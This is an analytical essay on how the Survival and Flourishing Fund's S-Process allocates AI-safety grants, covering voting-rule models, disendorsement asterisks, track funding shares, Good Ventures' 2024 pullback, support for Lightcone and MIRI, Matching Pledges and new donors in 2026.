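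If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person has about a 16% chance of judging the value to be positive. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and 87% in a group of twelve. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The group acts if its highest estimate is positive, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value, even though the average tends to be closer to it.

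Vetoes create the opposite problem. If any member can stop an initiative, the member with the lowest estimate of its value decides, and the group will abandon too many good ideas.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that when each member of a group can launch an initiative alone, each should be less willing to do so. One way to apply this is for each person to ask what the initiative would be worth if their own estimate were the highest in the group, since their decision matters only in that case. In an example where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, a sole actor should act on any positive estimate. With two possible actors, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A recommender could apply this by asking why nobody else wants to fund a favorite applicant. If nobody else has read the application, the lack of support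 is weak evidence against it.

### Six judges and two projects

Requiring more than one supporter prevents some bad grants but also some good ones. Setting budgets aside for now, suppose six recommenders judge independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project and a 30% chance of recognizing a good but unusual one.

| Supporters needed | Chance of funding the harmful project | Chance of funding the good project |
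|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 88% |
| 2 | 11% | 58% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 4 (a majority) | 0.1% | 7% |

A majority rule almost never funds the harmful project, but it misses the good one 93% of the time. If the two kinds of project are equally common and one does as much harm as the other does good, requiring two supporters works best. If harmful projects are only a tenth as common, requiring only one is better. With these numbers, the one-supporter rule beats the two-supporter rule as long as the total possible harm in the applicant pool is less than about 85% of the total possible good. SFF's design therefore depends on seriously harmful applications being rare or being stopped some other way.

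Adding recommenders makes the one-supporter rule riskier. With twelve instead of six, the harmful project is funded 72% of the time and the good one 99% of the time. Doubling the group adds 25 percentage points to the chance of funding the harmful project but only about 10 to the chance of funding the good one. However, recommenders don't all study every application. In 2026 they had to evaluate enough applications for each to get about three opinions, and with three judges the chance of funding is 27% for the harmful project and 66% for the good one.

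### Shared information, budgets and discussion

Real recommenders don't judge independently. They read the same applications, often through AI summaries, and know many of the same people. Suppose that half the time all six share a single judgment, right or wrong, and otherwise they judge independently as before:

| Rule | Harmful project, independent | Harmful project, half shared | Good project, independent | Good project, half shared |
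|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter | 47% | 28% | 88% | 59% |
| Majority of four | 0.1% | 5% | 7% | 19% |

When recommenders share the same information, SFF's rule and majority voting produce more similar results. A panel of like-minded people makes fewer isolated mistakes under SFF's rule, but it also finds fewer of the unusual projects the rule is meant to fund. Majority voting protects much less against mistakes, because four people who believe the same rumor are no better a check on it than one.

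A limited budget helps more, because a project then has to beat its supporter's other options instead of merely being better than nothing. This has much the same effect as the higher thresholds that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. In their model, when six people evaluate a project with a true value of −1, there is a 65% chance that at least one estimate exceeds 0, but only a 13% chance that at least one exceeds 1. A project with a true value of +1 would still pass the higher threshold 98% of the time.

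The bar for funding falls again as the budget grows. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation of an extra $5 million for 2025, Manifold for Charity would have received $580,000 and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence $360,000. Neither appears in that year's actual recommendations, so a modest increase in the budget would have turned two rejections into large grants, though both organizations may well deserve the money. A limited budget also doesn't stop a recommender from funding a harmful project if they misjudge it so badly that they rank it first.

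Discussion gives the other recommenders a chance to correct a lone supporter who is mistaken. Mowshowitz recalled that in 2021 several organizations had early supporters while other recommenders thought them harmful, and many of these organizations ended up with nothing. The group could also have issued an ultimatum in an extreme case, and he thought it would have done so if one particular organization had been about to get money. But he also saw risk aversion in these conversations, with people reluctant to fund a project if it had an obvious possible harm. This is a problem for ambitious work that could plausibly go wrong.

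Agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that the group is right. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European research program, cites earlier research on large panels which found that discussion reduced disagreement without making the final scores more reliable.

Jaan Tallinn's final adjustments are a further check, but they work only if he hears the objection and has time to weigh it. He can't tell from a value curve at zero that someone considers the project dangerous.

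### From a veto to an asterisk

SFF first dealt with strong objections by letting any recommender veto the official endorsement of a grant. The funder could still pay, but the grant would not appear among the round's results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) both describe this rule. As a result, readers of these announcements couldn't tell which disputed grants had been left out.

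In the second round of 2021, the recommenders unanimously gave up their veto. Mowshowitz explained that having a veto and not using it would have looked like an endorsement. He would have felt obliged to veto one organization, and two others if they had come close to getting money. Without the veto, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could list everything, and nobody had to approve of it all. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) drops the veto clause but gives recommenders no other public way to object.

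The asterisk filled that gap. By the next round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) was marking a grant as "controversial" if a recommender wanted to disendorse it publicly. SFF reported no asterisks in the three rounds after that, but three more recommendations received them in 2024 and 2025:

| Round | Organization | Recommended | Where the money came from | Disendorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
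| 2022, first half | Earth Law Center | $100,000 | Not listed | 1 |
| 2024 | Charter Cities Institute | $119,000 | Freedom Track | 2 |
| 2025 | Ovelle Bio | $667,000 | Main Track $559,000; Synthetic Mean Recommender $108,000 | 2 or more |
| 2025 | Zig Zag Technology | $30,000 | Freedom Track | 1 |

The three recommendations marked as opposed in 2024 and 2025 total $816,000, or about 1.5% of the money recommended in those rounds. Opposition was probably more common than that. Recommenders may stay quiet because a public mark can damage an organization's reputation, and projects that lost their supporters during the discussions never reach the list. SFF publishes neither the objectors' names nor their reasons, so an outsider can't tell whether someone thought Ovelle Bio was dangerous or just a poor use of $667,000.

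Whether an organization gets an asterisk also seems to depend on who is on the panel. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own systems of governance, was recommended for $261,000 in the first half of 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists another $315,000 for it. Neither recommendation had an asterisk. The Earth Law Center had an asterisk in 2022 but not in the second round of 2023, when it received $24,000. The organizations may have changed between rounds, but a different set of recommenders is enough to explain the difference.

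### Letting recommenders record harm

Ovelle Bio got $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender even though at least two people publicly objected to it. This can easily happen if recommenders can't enter anything below zero. Suppose two of six recommenders value a project's next dollar at 9 and the other four enter zero. The average is 3, whether those four know nothing about the project or consider it a disaster. If two of those four could enter −9 instead, the average would be 0.

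After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz proposed allowing and encouraging recommenders to enter negative values. Recommenders have no common scale, so if these values were simply averaged with the rest, anyone could enter −1,000 and block a project from receiving the money allocated by the average. His version avoids this by making negative values highly visible and letting the other recommenders decide how to respond. He also wanted to distinguish people persuaded by an argument from those who deferred to a colleague without being convinced. SFF's announcements through 2025 don't mention negative values.

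One could also count objections without giving them a size. Suppose each of the six judges independently has a 50% chance of objecting to the harmful project and a 10% chance of objecting to the good one. The chances of support stay at 10% and 30%, and the remaining judges are indifferent. Any project with a supporter gets money unless enough people object:

| Objections needed to block a project | Harmful project funded | Good project funded |
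|---|---|---|
| No number is enough | 47% | 88% |
| 3 | 21% | 87% |
| 2 | 7% | 79% |
| 1 | 1% | 48% |

Letting three objectors block a project cuts the chance of funding a harmful one by more than half and blocks almost no good projects. Giving each individual a veto is much worse because it blocks nearly half of the good projects that would otherwise get through. Requiring two objections also does better on both measures than requiring two supporters, which gave 11% and 58%. The benefit depends on judges recognizing harm more reliably than unusual merit, and on their objecting honestly. A recommender might object to a rival's favorite in the hope that the rival's money would then go to a project they both like.

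### How much support comes from a single track

Outsiders can't count the grants that had only one supporter without the individual value curves, but the 2024 and 2025 results show how much each track recommended for each organization. A rough test is to count the entries where a single track accounts for at least 90% of the total recommendation. The totals below include money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which doesn't count as a track, and leave out any excess from Speculation Grants.

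| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed recommendations | 80 | 88 |
| At least 90% from the Main Track | 23 | 15 |
| At least 90% from the Freedom Track | 17 | 28 |
| At least 90% from the Fairness Track | 7 | 3 |
| All three | 47 (59%) | 46 (52%) |

These entries account for about two-thirds of the money recommended in 2024 and 42% in 2025. The one-supporter principle may therefore shape a large part of the results, although these figures are only indirect evidence. All six Main Track recommenders might have liked an organization that only their track funded. Recommenders on other tracks might have liked it too but not funded it because it already had enough money. The Freedom and Fairness entries are somewhat better evidence because each of those tracks has only three members. The test can also miss disputed grants. Ovelle Bio, for example, falls below the cutoff because it got 84% of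 its money from the Main Track.

Support for the same organization can move from one track to another. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute's $53,000 recommendation in 2024 came entirely from the Freedom Track, and its $85,000 recommendation in 2025 came entirely from the Main Track. An applicant without broad support may thus find a supporter each year, but it has little reason to expect to.

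A lone supporter on a heavily funded track can do more for an applicant. The table sets the 2025 track totals beside those for 2024 and SFF's estimates for both years:

| Recommenders' track | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $3–10M | $11.78M | $6–12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom | $1–3M | $3.29M | $2–4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness | $1–3M | $2.26M | $2–4M | $1.8M |
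| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $1.69M | none | $3.58M |

The Freedom Track's share of all recommended money rose from 17% to 41% in a year. In 2025, an unusual project therefore had a far better chance of funding if it appealed to one Freedom recommender than if it appealed to one Fairness recommender.

### What research funders have learned about disagreement

Scientific funders usually ask several experts to score a proposal and then rely heavily on the average. They have also studied how often those experts disagree, which can help in judging SFF's design. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programs at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund. The correlation here is roughly the share of the variation in average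 scores that reflects differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. At the low end, a different set of reviewers could easily have picked different winners.

Reviewers agree more in some programs than in others. The Marie Curie study found high agreement among reviewers, who usually worked in groups of three, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it.

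Choosing reviewers differently may not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether agreement was related to factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. Several relationships were statistically significant, but most were small. SFF would therefore probably still see wide disagreement if it recruited more experienced recommenders. Some of that disagreement is useful, since people with different expertise should notice different things.

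*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* examined whether pairs of reviewers would place an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. A rule requiring both reviewers' approval would therefore reject many of the strongest applications. The gap is partly due to where the line was drawn. Reviewers' scores differed more on poor applications, but a disagreement between "fair" and "deficient" doesn't change whether an application is funded.

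The study links this to earlier findings that reviewers agree more readily on weaknesses than on strengths. If the same is true of SFF's recommenders, independent objections to a project from several of them are useful evidence, but the S-Process has no formal way to use it.

The closest evidence on letting one person overrule a panel comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency that funds risky energy technology. Outside experts score each full proposal on its impact, technical merit, team and management plan. A program director, hired for a three-year term, then recommends which proposals to fund and doesn't have to follow the scores. The agency's head nearly always accepts these recommendations. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the proposals that directors chose from 2009 to 2015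 with those that would have been chosen on scores alone.

About half of the funded projects had low scores. Directors were more likely to choose a proposal when its reviewers disagreed, particularly if at least one championed it. They also seemed to favor proposals that reviewers called "creative." On average, the low-scoring projects did as well as the others on short-term measures based on patents, publications and dealings with the market.

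This supports SFF's view that a low average shouldn't rule out a project with a strong supporter. It is less clear that the directors could spot hidden quality. If the scores had little to do with later success, low-scoring projects chosen at random might also have done as well as the rest. The study can't show how the rejected proposals would have turned out, and a few years is a short time for research meant to transform the energy system.

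An ARPA-E director also has more information than a typical SFF recommender, including several expert reviews of each proposal and the applicant's replies. The director then manages the project and can find out when a bold choice was wrong, which SFF's recommenders have no regular way to do. Above all, a failed battery project mostly wastes money, while a misguided AI safety project could make advanced AI more dangerous. The ARPA-E results are therefore better evidence about the good projects that averaging misses than about the harm one enthusiastic funder might do.

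The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests a similar approach for government agencies. They could fund some proposals that receive both very high and very low scores from reviewers who haven't seen each other's comments, and give program officers more freedom to bypass the ratings. The organization benefited from SFF's approach, receiving a $70,000 recommendation in the first half of 2022.

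A "golden ticket" similarly lets a reviewer fund one proposal whatever the rest of the panel thinks. Because reviewers get only one ticket, they have to save it for the project they believe in most, and a reviewer with poor judgment can fund only one bad project this way. An SFF recommender can back any number of projects alone until the money runs out, so the damage from one person's poor judgment depends mainly on how much money the funder allocates through them.

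## What the process has meant for organizations that larger funders declined

An AI safety group with no grant from Coefficient Giving may have been turned down or may never have applied, so statements by funders and applicants are better evidence of rejection than gaps in a grant list. The most revealing statements date from 2024, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. That year Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes."

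### Why Good Ventures pulled back

The areas Good Ventures left accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one program. Good Ventures said it had taken on too many areas, each of which took up its leaders' time and energy. It conceded that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded, and said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

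In *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum post about the change, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. The only affected area he named was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Based on what they had heard, readers added wild animals, invertebrates and gene editing.

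Moskovitz gave his own reasons in the discussion below the post. One was that every area took some of his attention and energy, even when Open Philanthropy's staff chose the grants, and he considered his energy, tolerance for stress and political influence scarcer than money. He still accepted these demands for work he was convinced by. For example, he continued his national political work although he worried about retribution for it. He also had a mild doubt about impact, because he had thought for a long time about whether insects were a better use of money than chickens, cows or pigs and was not convinced that they were.

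Reputation was another reason. Moskovitz thought work on digital minds encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humans, as in the *Terminator* films. He expected this to hurt the wider movement as well as himself. But he objected when readers reduced his explanation to public relations.

Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did with his money. In 2019, Good Ventures funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, although the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin. He once suggested giving a lump sum to an independent grantmaker, but his staff told him that critics would hold him responsible for its choices too.

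This concern applied especially to the rationality community around LessWrong. Its members try to judge ideas separately from the people who hold them, and Moskovitz thought this made room for people with fringe opinions. He had first tried to exclude only the grants that troubled him, but couldn't predict which ones would. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV [expected value]."

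Another donor could therefore fund much of what Good Ventures dropped without disagreeing with Moskovitz about its value. For example, a donor who supports LessWrong may be less bothered than he is by being associated with it, though one who prefers insect welfare to chicken welfare does disagree with him.

Good Ventures later loosened some of its restrictions. In October 2025, it became open to funding work on digital minds again and agreed to consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future. By then, other donors were already funding some of this work. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that Longview Philanthropy had helped build the field of digital sentience. In some of the areas Good Ventures had left, organizations therefore had alternatives besides the Survival and Flourishing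 Fund (SFF).

### Lightcone Infrastructure

The best-documented refusal concerns Lightcone Infrastructure, the group behind LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* describes two grants totaling $4.5 million over two years for work that included LessWrong and shared offices. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) describes two more, totaling $2.96 million over two years. Most of that money was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

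In the 2024 discussion, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, said he had wanted money to develop and run Lightspeed Grants, which he hoped would let donors besides Jaan Tallinn use the S-Process. By his account, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him it wouldn't fund any project except LessWrong, before asking how much the others would cost. Earlier conversations had given him the impression that its staff considered his work on SFF and Lightspeed a waste of time.

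One commenter replied that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for a system that gave away his own money. Habryka agreed that this was a reasonable view of the funding decision, but was more troubled that Open Philanthropy had discouraged the work. Moskovitz said he was sorry if that had happened, because he also wanted the field to have more donors.

The 2024 decision ruled out more than the earlier refusal had. Habryka wrote that Lightcone obviously worked on AI safety, but apparently not in a way that Open Philanthropy could still support. He called the policy a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. He had lost funding and considered Open Philanthropy's overall portfolio harmful, so he is not a neutral witness. But Moskovitz confirmed the main point, replying that he couldn't know every grantee and had needed to exclude work in "broad strokes."

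SFF replaced part of the lost money at first and more of it later:

| Source | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, earlier grants | $4,500,000 | Over two years |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $2,960,000 | Over two years, including the exit grant |
| SFF, 2024 | $513,500 | Includes a $420,000 Speculation Grant |
| SFF, 2025 | $1,311,000 | Includes a $500,000 Matching Pledge |
| SFF, 2026 Main Round | About $3,700,000 | Includes a Matching Pledge |

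The 2024 and 2025 recommendations total $1.82 million, well below either pair of grants from Open Philanthropy. Lightcone still needed about $2 million to keep operating through 2026, and Habryka expected to shut it down and sell its event venue, Lighthaven, if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised through one online appeal. Other gifts may have arrived separately, but the margin seems to have been thin. Lightcone already had SFF's promise of matching money when it made this appeal, but it still needed donors outside the S-Process to secure its future.

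### MIRI and its two recommenders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is harder to classify. Habryka listed it among the organizations that Open Philanthropy had supported at some point. It has close ties to the rationality community, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong. Moskovitz's remarks about that community make it plausible that Good Ventures would have avoided MIRI after 2024. But he was explaining a general policy, not a decision about MIRI, so his remarks are weaker evidence about MIRI than the exit grant is about Lightcone.

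The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $54,000 for MIRI in 2024, of which a Speculation Grant had already covered $40,000. In 2025 it recommended $1,607,000, about 30 times as much. The Freedom Track accounted for all of the 2024 amount and $1,561,000 of the 2025 amount.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, both sat on the Main Track in 2025, when it recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. If both had to recuse themselves, that could explain the low figure, but there are reasons to doubt that it made much difference. The track had recommended nothing for MIRI in 2024, when neither was among its named members, and its other four recommenders were free to support MIRI in 2025.

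Another recommender's group was in a similar position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, introduces a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a policy group he advises and raises money for. In 2024, his track recommended $33,000 for the group's legal entity, the Balsa Policy Institute. If he could not vote on it, at least one of the track's other two recommenders must have supported it.

Soares and Bourgon might have given MIRI a lot if the rules had let them, but some of their support would have replaced money from the Freedom Track. The rule probably changed who funded MIRI more than how much MIRI got. It also left Soares and Bourgon more money to direct to other applicants. The effect on the Synthetic Mean Recommender would have been small too. If it counted their missing curves as zeros, the average value for MIRI would have been one-sixth lower, and MIRI got nothing from the average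 in either year.

The increase came from the Freedom Track, and that track's larger budget explains only part of it. The track directed a little over four times as much money in 2025 as in 2024, but its recommendation for MIRI rose 29-fold, from under 2% of the track's money to 11%. At least two of the track's three members served in both years. The published totals don't show whether a new third member valued MIRI highly, the returning members changed their minds, or MIRI asked for more.

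Recusal may also have missed a less direct connection. Lightcone built the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. That year, $1,245,000 of Lightcone's $1,311,000 came from the track on which Soares sat. But Soares may have had nothing to do with this recommendation.

### Groups that larger funders may have avoided

SFF also gives substantial amounts to researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideally rational agent would reason and act. In the 2025 results, seven awards for such work and closely related theory total $1.67 million:

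| Recipient | 2025 recommendation |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | $165,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, algorithm design | $79,000 |

Several recommenders must have valued this specialized work, because the Main and Freedom tracks contributed similar amounts to the grants and the Synthetic Mean Recommender supplied about a fifth of the money, twice its share of the whole round. Support for the Eisenstat program also broadened between 2024, when all $103,000 came from the Freedom Track, and 2025, when the Main Track contributed the most.

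In the 2024 discussion, Habryka listed decision theory, a related subject, among the neglected questions that first drew Tallinn and other donors to the field. Much of this work grew out of the same community as LessWrong, so Moskovitz's policy could plausibly have affected these researchers. But this doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy turned down any of the seven projects.

The same caution applies to Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behavior in AI systems. SFF recommended $586,000 for it in 2024, all from the Main Track, and $1,133,000 in 2025, with similar amounts from the Main and Freedom tracks and $216,000 from the average. Palisade clearly had broad support among SFF's recommenders. They may have seen something larger funders had missed, but their support is equally consistent with larger funders liking Palisade too.

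At least one statement covers right-leaning policy groups as a category. Good Ventures became open to more right-of-center AI policy work in 2025, which implied that it had previously accepted less. People already disagreed about how much less. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone asked for examples of right-of-center work that Open Philanthropy had funded. One reply pointed to Civita, a Norwegian think tank that discussed foreign aid with conservative lawmakers. The person who had raised the subject replied that they meant US politics, where "right of center" means something different.

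The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group in the United States, received recommendations of $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025. The Main Track contributed more than the Freedom Track in both years, so the group didn't depend on the panel most likely to share its politics. SFF's grants can't show that Good Ventures avoided the group for political reasons, but if it did, they helped fill the gap.

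### Grants that don't fit a rescue story

It would be easy to cast SFF as the funder that rescues what others reject, but much of its money goes to well-connected organizations. In 2025, it recommended $3.25 million for four of them:

| Organization | Recommendation | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation's technology and security center | $1,022,000 | Freedom Track, $749,000 |
| FAR AI, a technical research group | $919,000 | Synthetic Mean Recommender, $676,000 |
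| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $756,000 | Synthetic Mean Recommender, $431,000 |
| Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) | $548,000 | Freedom Track, $265,000 |

RAND and METR together received slightly more than the $2.92 million that went to Lightcone and MIRI. RAND is a large, long-established research institution, and Mowshowitz thought METR needed little from SFF beyond an endorsement.

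The terms of the Matching Pledges suggest that FAR AI and GovAI also expected to find other donors. Each chose a matching rate of $0.25 for every dollar raised elsewhere. To receive its full pledge, FAR AI needed to raise about $2.9 million and GovAI about $2.8 million. An organization without other sources of money would have had little reason to accept these terms.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender particularly helps organizations that larger funders declined. In 2025, FAR AI and GovAI received nearly a third of the money it directed, while MIRI received none. The average rewards broad approval, which is also likely to impress other funders.

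In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended grants to two other grantmakers, $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Each was nearly ten times what it recommended for MIRI that year.

SFF won't necessarily fund an organization that larger funders declined. Habryka told Chen that SFF is risk averse and opinionated about which grants it allows. SFF's 2026 limits on "advocacy" projects could also have disadvantaged groups that campaign to pause AI development, depending on how the fund applied them.

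An organization that does get help can't count on the same amount next time. SFF recommended 81% more money in 2025 than in 2024, but individual organizations did much better or worse than that:

| Organization | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | $64,000 | $706,000 |
| METR | $204,000 | $548,000 |
| FAR AI | $383,000 | $919,000 |
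| Palisade Research | $586,000 | $1,133,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 |
| MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers | $639,000 | $289,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $565,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |

Recommendations for METR and FAR AI grew faster than those for Palisade or the Foundation for American Innovation, so the extra money didn't go mainly to groups on the margins. The Center for AI Safety's recommendation fell by three-quarters in a year when SFF had far more to give. Some of these changes may reflect smaller requests or new funding from other sources. But an organization that hired staff after one good year could be in trouble the next.

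### Depending on Tallinn

Tallinn supplied all the money in 2024 and 2025, however varied SFF's recommenders were. MIRI's $1.56 million depended on his willingness to give so much through the Freedom Track as well as on the enthusiasm of that track's recommenders. An organization that turned to SFF after losing Good Ventures was still relying on one wealthy person, who could also decide that the drawbacks of supporting it had become too great.

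Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about how donors like Tallinn come to support such groups. Habryka argued that unusual projects, including LessWrong, MIRI and research on very distant futures, had done much to attract Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. If so, cutting funding for those projects could eventually reduce the number of alternative donors. Moskovitz doubted that these three would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's grants, and thought that a less eccentric movement might have attracted a much larger coalition.

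Their disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on which donors would have appeared under different circumstances. Moskovitz briefly thought more donors were coming when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder funded many of the same causes, began giving. FTX's collapse in 2022 ended that hope. Berger (2025) writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was also approaching the level of spending its founders intended, so Open Philanthropy would increasingly have to look to other donors for growth.

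### What the Matching Pledges required

Matching Pledges, which SFF intended partly to make its grantees less dependent on SFF, accounted for $9.71 million, or 28%, of the money recommended in 2025. SFF lists the terms for 29 pledges worth $8.83 million. The other $0.88 million consisted of Speculation Grants that recipients also had to match.

The organizations would have needed to raise about $15.4 million from others to claim all 29 pledges in full. FAR AI, GovAI, Lightcone and the Effective Institutions Project, which chose the lowest rate of $0.25 per outside dollar, accounted for $9.1 million of this.

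The table below shows how the rate affects an organization's reliance on Tallinn. The last column compares SFF's whole recommendation, including the pledge, with the outside money needed to claim the full pledge, and leaves out the organization's other income.

| Organization | Pledge | SFF money per outside dollar | Outside money needed | Tallinn's share of the combined sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
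| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | $3.00 | $90,000 | 77% |
| Palisade Research | $928,000 | $1.00 | $928,000 | 55% |
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | $1.00 | $1,392,000 | 54% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $500,000 | $0.25 | $2,000,000 | 40% |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | $0.25 | $2,876,000 | 24% |
| GovAI | $696,000 | $0.25 | $2,784,000 | 21% |

The pledges diversified funding most for organizations that could already expect large donations. A struggling organization had more reason to choose a rate it could meet, which would leave it more dependent on Tallinn. Lightcone was the exception, choosing a demanding rate despite its precarious finances.

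A matching pledge also moves risk from the funder to the recipient. At least 87% of MIRI's $1.6 million recommendation in 2025 depended on MIRI raising matching donations by the end of the year. The rest was a Speculation Grant, which may also have required a match. The $1.6 million was therefore the most MIRI could receive from the recommendation. An outright grant of half that size might have been more useful for deciding whom to hire.

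The $9.71 million is likewise the most that Tallinn could have paid, because SFF published it before the recipients' deadlines, the last of which was September 30, 2026. Lightcone's appeal, for example, advertised a match of 12.5 cents per dollar on the first $2.6 million, for a maximum of $325,000, which is less generous than the match SFF lists. If all of the $1,457,155 raised through its online appeal qualified, Lightcone earned about $182,000 in matching funds, or 56% of the maximum. Gifts made in other ways could have increased that amount.

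Even a fully claimed pledge may not have brought in new donors, because SFF also matches gifts that people had already promised. In the discussion of *Lightcone Commons*, a recipient of an SFF Matching Pledge wrote that much of the matching "isn't really counterfactual," meaning the donors would have given anyway. The same person warned that money from Coefficient could end up matching Moskovitz's own contributions through another program, so two apparently independent gifts would come from the same fortune.

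Lightcone Commons gives applications no automatic boost for matching offers. Applicants can still mention one, and evaluators decide whether it makes the grant more cost-effective. Habryka doesn't expect many applicants to do this.

### New donors in 2026

A larger change came from Moskovitz himself, who apparently supplied nearly half of the money in SFF's 2026 Main Round. Two years after Habryka complained of a blacklist, Moskovitz also planned to give about $5 million through the first round of Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, and $10 million over its first year if that round went well.

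The platform avoids some of what bothered Moskovitz in 2024. Funders see the simulated grants first and can withdraw if they dislike them, and a round ends only once all funders have approved their own allocations. Moskovitz can therefore support projects he likes without taking responsibility for an independent grantmaker's later choices. He can also keep avoiding the same groups as before, although nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant to them.

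Moskovitz's participation benefits Lightcone whatever he funds. The platform charges funders 3%, with discounts for large amounts, so $5 million would bring Lightcone up to $150,000 in fees. The fees pay for running the platform, and Lightcone earns them without having to persuade him to support LessWrong.

Tallinn offered $10 million for the platform's first round on the condition that other funders gave at least as much. Other funders tentatively offered about $14.3 million, including roughly $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. On those figures, Tallinn's share would be about 41%, whereas he supplied all of SFF's money in 2025. His condition works like a Matching Pledge for a whole round, but it is a stronger test of new support because it requires other large donors to take part, instead of counting gifts that each applicant might have received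 anyway. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* reports that the round's grants have been decided.

More donors may come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Lightcone Commons had planned to announce its first recommendations by about October 23, so the January 2027 round is the first that could easily receive money from the offering.

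Zvi Mowshowitz expects people who sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI to bring a lot of money into philanthropy. He worries that, by default, they will choose safe, easily understood projects or hand their money to cautious grantmakers who all make the same mistakes. Organizations like GovAI and METR would then gain more than LessWrong or a lone mathematician. MIRI has another problem with Anthropic's shareholders, since it argues that nobody should build the kind of AI that companies like Anthropic are trying to build.

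But these donors will outnumber the field's current large funders, and some may care little about the associations that troubled Moskovitz. An unusual organization needs to interest only one or two of them. Soares and Yudkowsky are among the first evaluators on Lightcone Commons, so a new donor who shares their outlook can follow their recommendations without knowing the field, although such a donor would do better to consult someone else about MIRI itself.
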